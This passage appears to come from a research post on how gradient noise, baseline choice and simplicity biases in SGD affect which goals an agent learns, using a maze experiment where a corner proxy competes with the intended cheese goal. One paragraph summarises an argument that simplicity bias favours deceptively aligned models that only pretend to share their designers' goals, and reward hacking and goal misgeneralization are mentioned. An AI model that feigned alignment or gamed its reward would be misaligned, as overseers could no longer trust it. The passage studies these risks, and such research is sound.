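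More recent work on AI motivations starts from the same ambiguity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI could score well in training whether it pursues reward itself, follows a collection of context-dependent habits or pursues an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* concludes that when several motivations are equally successful, which one emerges depends on what it calls "implicit priors", such as simplicity. Gradient noise could be part of such a prior if it favours some of these motivations over others.

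### Noise and simplicity in arguments about learned goals

Most arguments that link training to learned goals involve simplicity but not noise. For example, *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* argues that gradient descent's bias towards simplicity favours a model that only pretends to share its designers' goals, because a genuinely aligned model has to represent very specific goals. That argument depends on a measure of simplicity that applies to goals inside a network, and the corner and cheese experiments are still far from providing one.

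*SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021) argues that parameters should drift towards regions with less gradient noise during training. It compares them to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. The grain lingers in the cool water because molecules knock it about less there. The post derives an extra drift term proportional to the rate at which the noise covariance changes across parameter space.

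In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected that slow movement doesn't always cause accumulation. Air moves slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but it doesn't become denser there. johnswentworth replied with the example of a random walk that leaves some places less often than others. If it leaves one place half as often as another, it spends twice as long there. This reply fits gradient training, where the noise in a step depends on the parameters before it. The policy with two cues behaves the same way. For a given $z$, its gradient is least noisy when the cheese weight is zero, and noise moves the policy there.

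In reinforcement learning, the baseline helps determine which regions have low gradient noise. With no baseline, noise is low where returns are close to zero or the policy is nearly deterministic. With a value baseline, it is also low where the policy reliably gets the return that the baseline predicts, even if that return is high. Changing the baseline can therefore change both the direction and speed of the drift caused by gradient noise.

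Solutions with low gradient noise aren't necessarily flat. IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, summarizes a recent, exactly solvable model in which SGD tends toward solutions with small gradient fluctuations, and uneven noise in the data can lead it to arbitrarily sharp ones. Training can also favor flat solutions without any gradient noise. As johnswentworth notes, a broad basin fills more of parameter space than a narrow one, so training is more likely to start in it or reach it by chance.

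*QAPR 4 inductive biases*, Quintin's roundup of papers on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, also discusses flat basins. Training and test data come from the same distribution, so a solution for one probably lies near a solution for the other in parameter space, and a broad basin is more likely to contain both. This argument doesn't cover goal misgeneralization, where the new situations differ from the training ones in exactly the way that separates the two goals.

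Gradient noise might remove fragile strategies, just as the flatness-seeking methods seem to have removed some narrow kinds of reward hacking. That would help only if the bad strategies are the fragile ones.

The corner goal isn't fragile in this way. It works in nearly every training maze, and in the open grid it appeared earlier than the cheese goal and had a lower estimated complexity. *SGD's Bias* opens with the intuition that training loses structures that are useful only sometimes and keeps consistently useful ones. This counts against the cheese goal, because when the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, the part of the network that looks for it elsewhere is useful at most 1% of the time. If noise wears away rarely used structures, it would wear away the part that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and a baseline that reduces gradient noise would help preserve that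 part.
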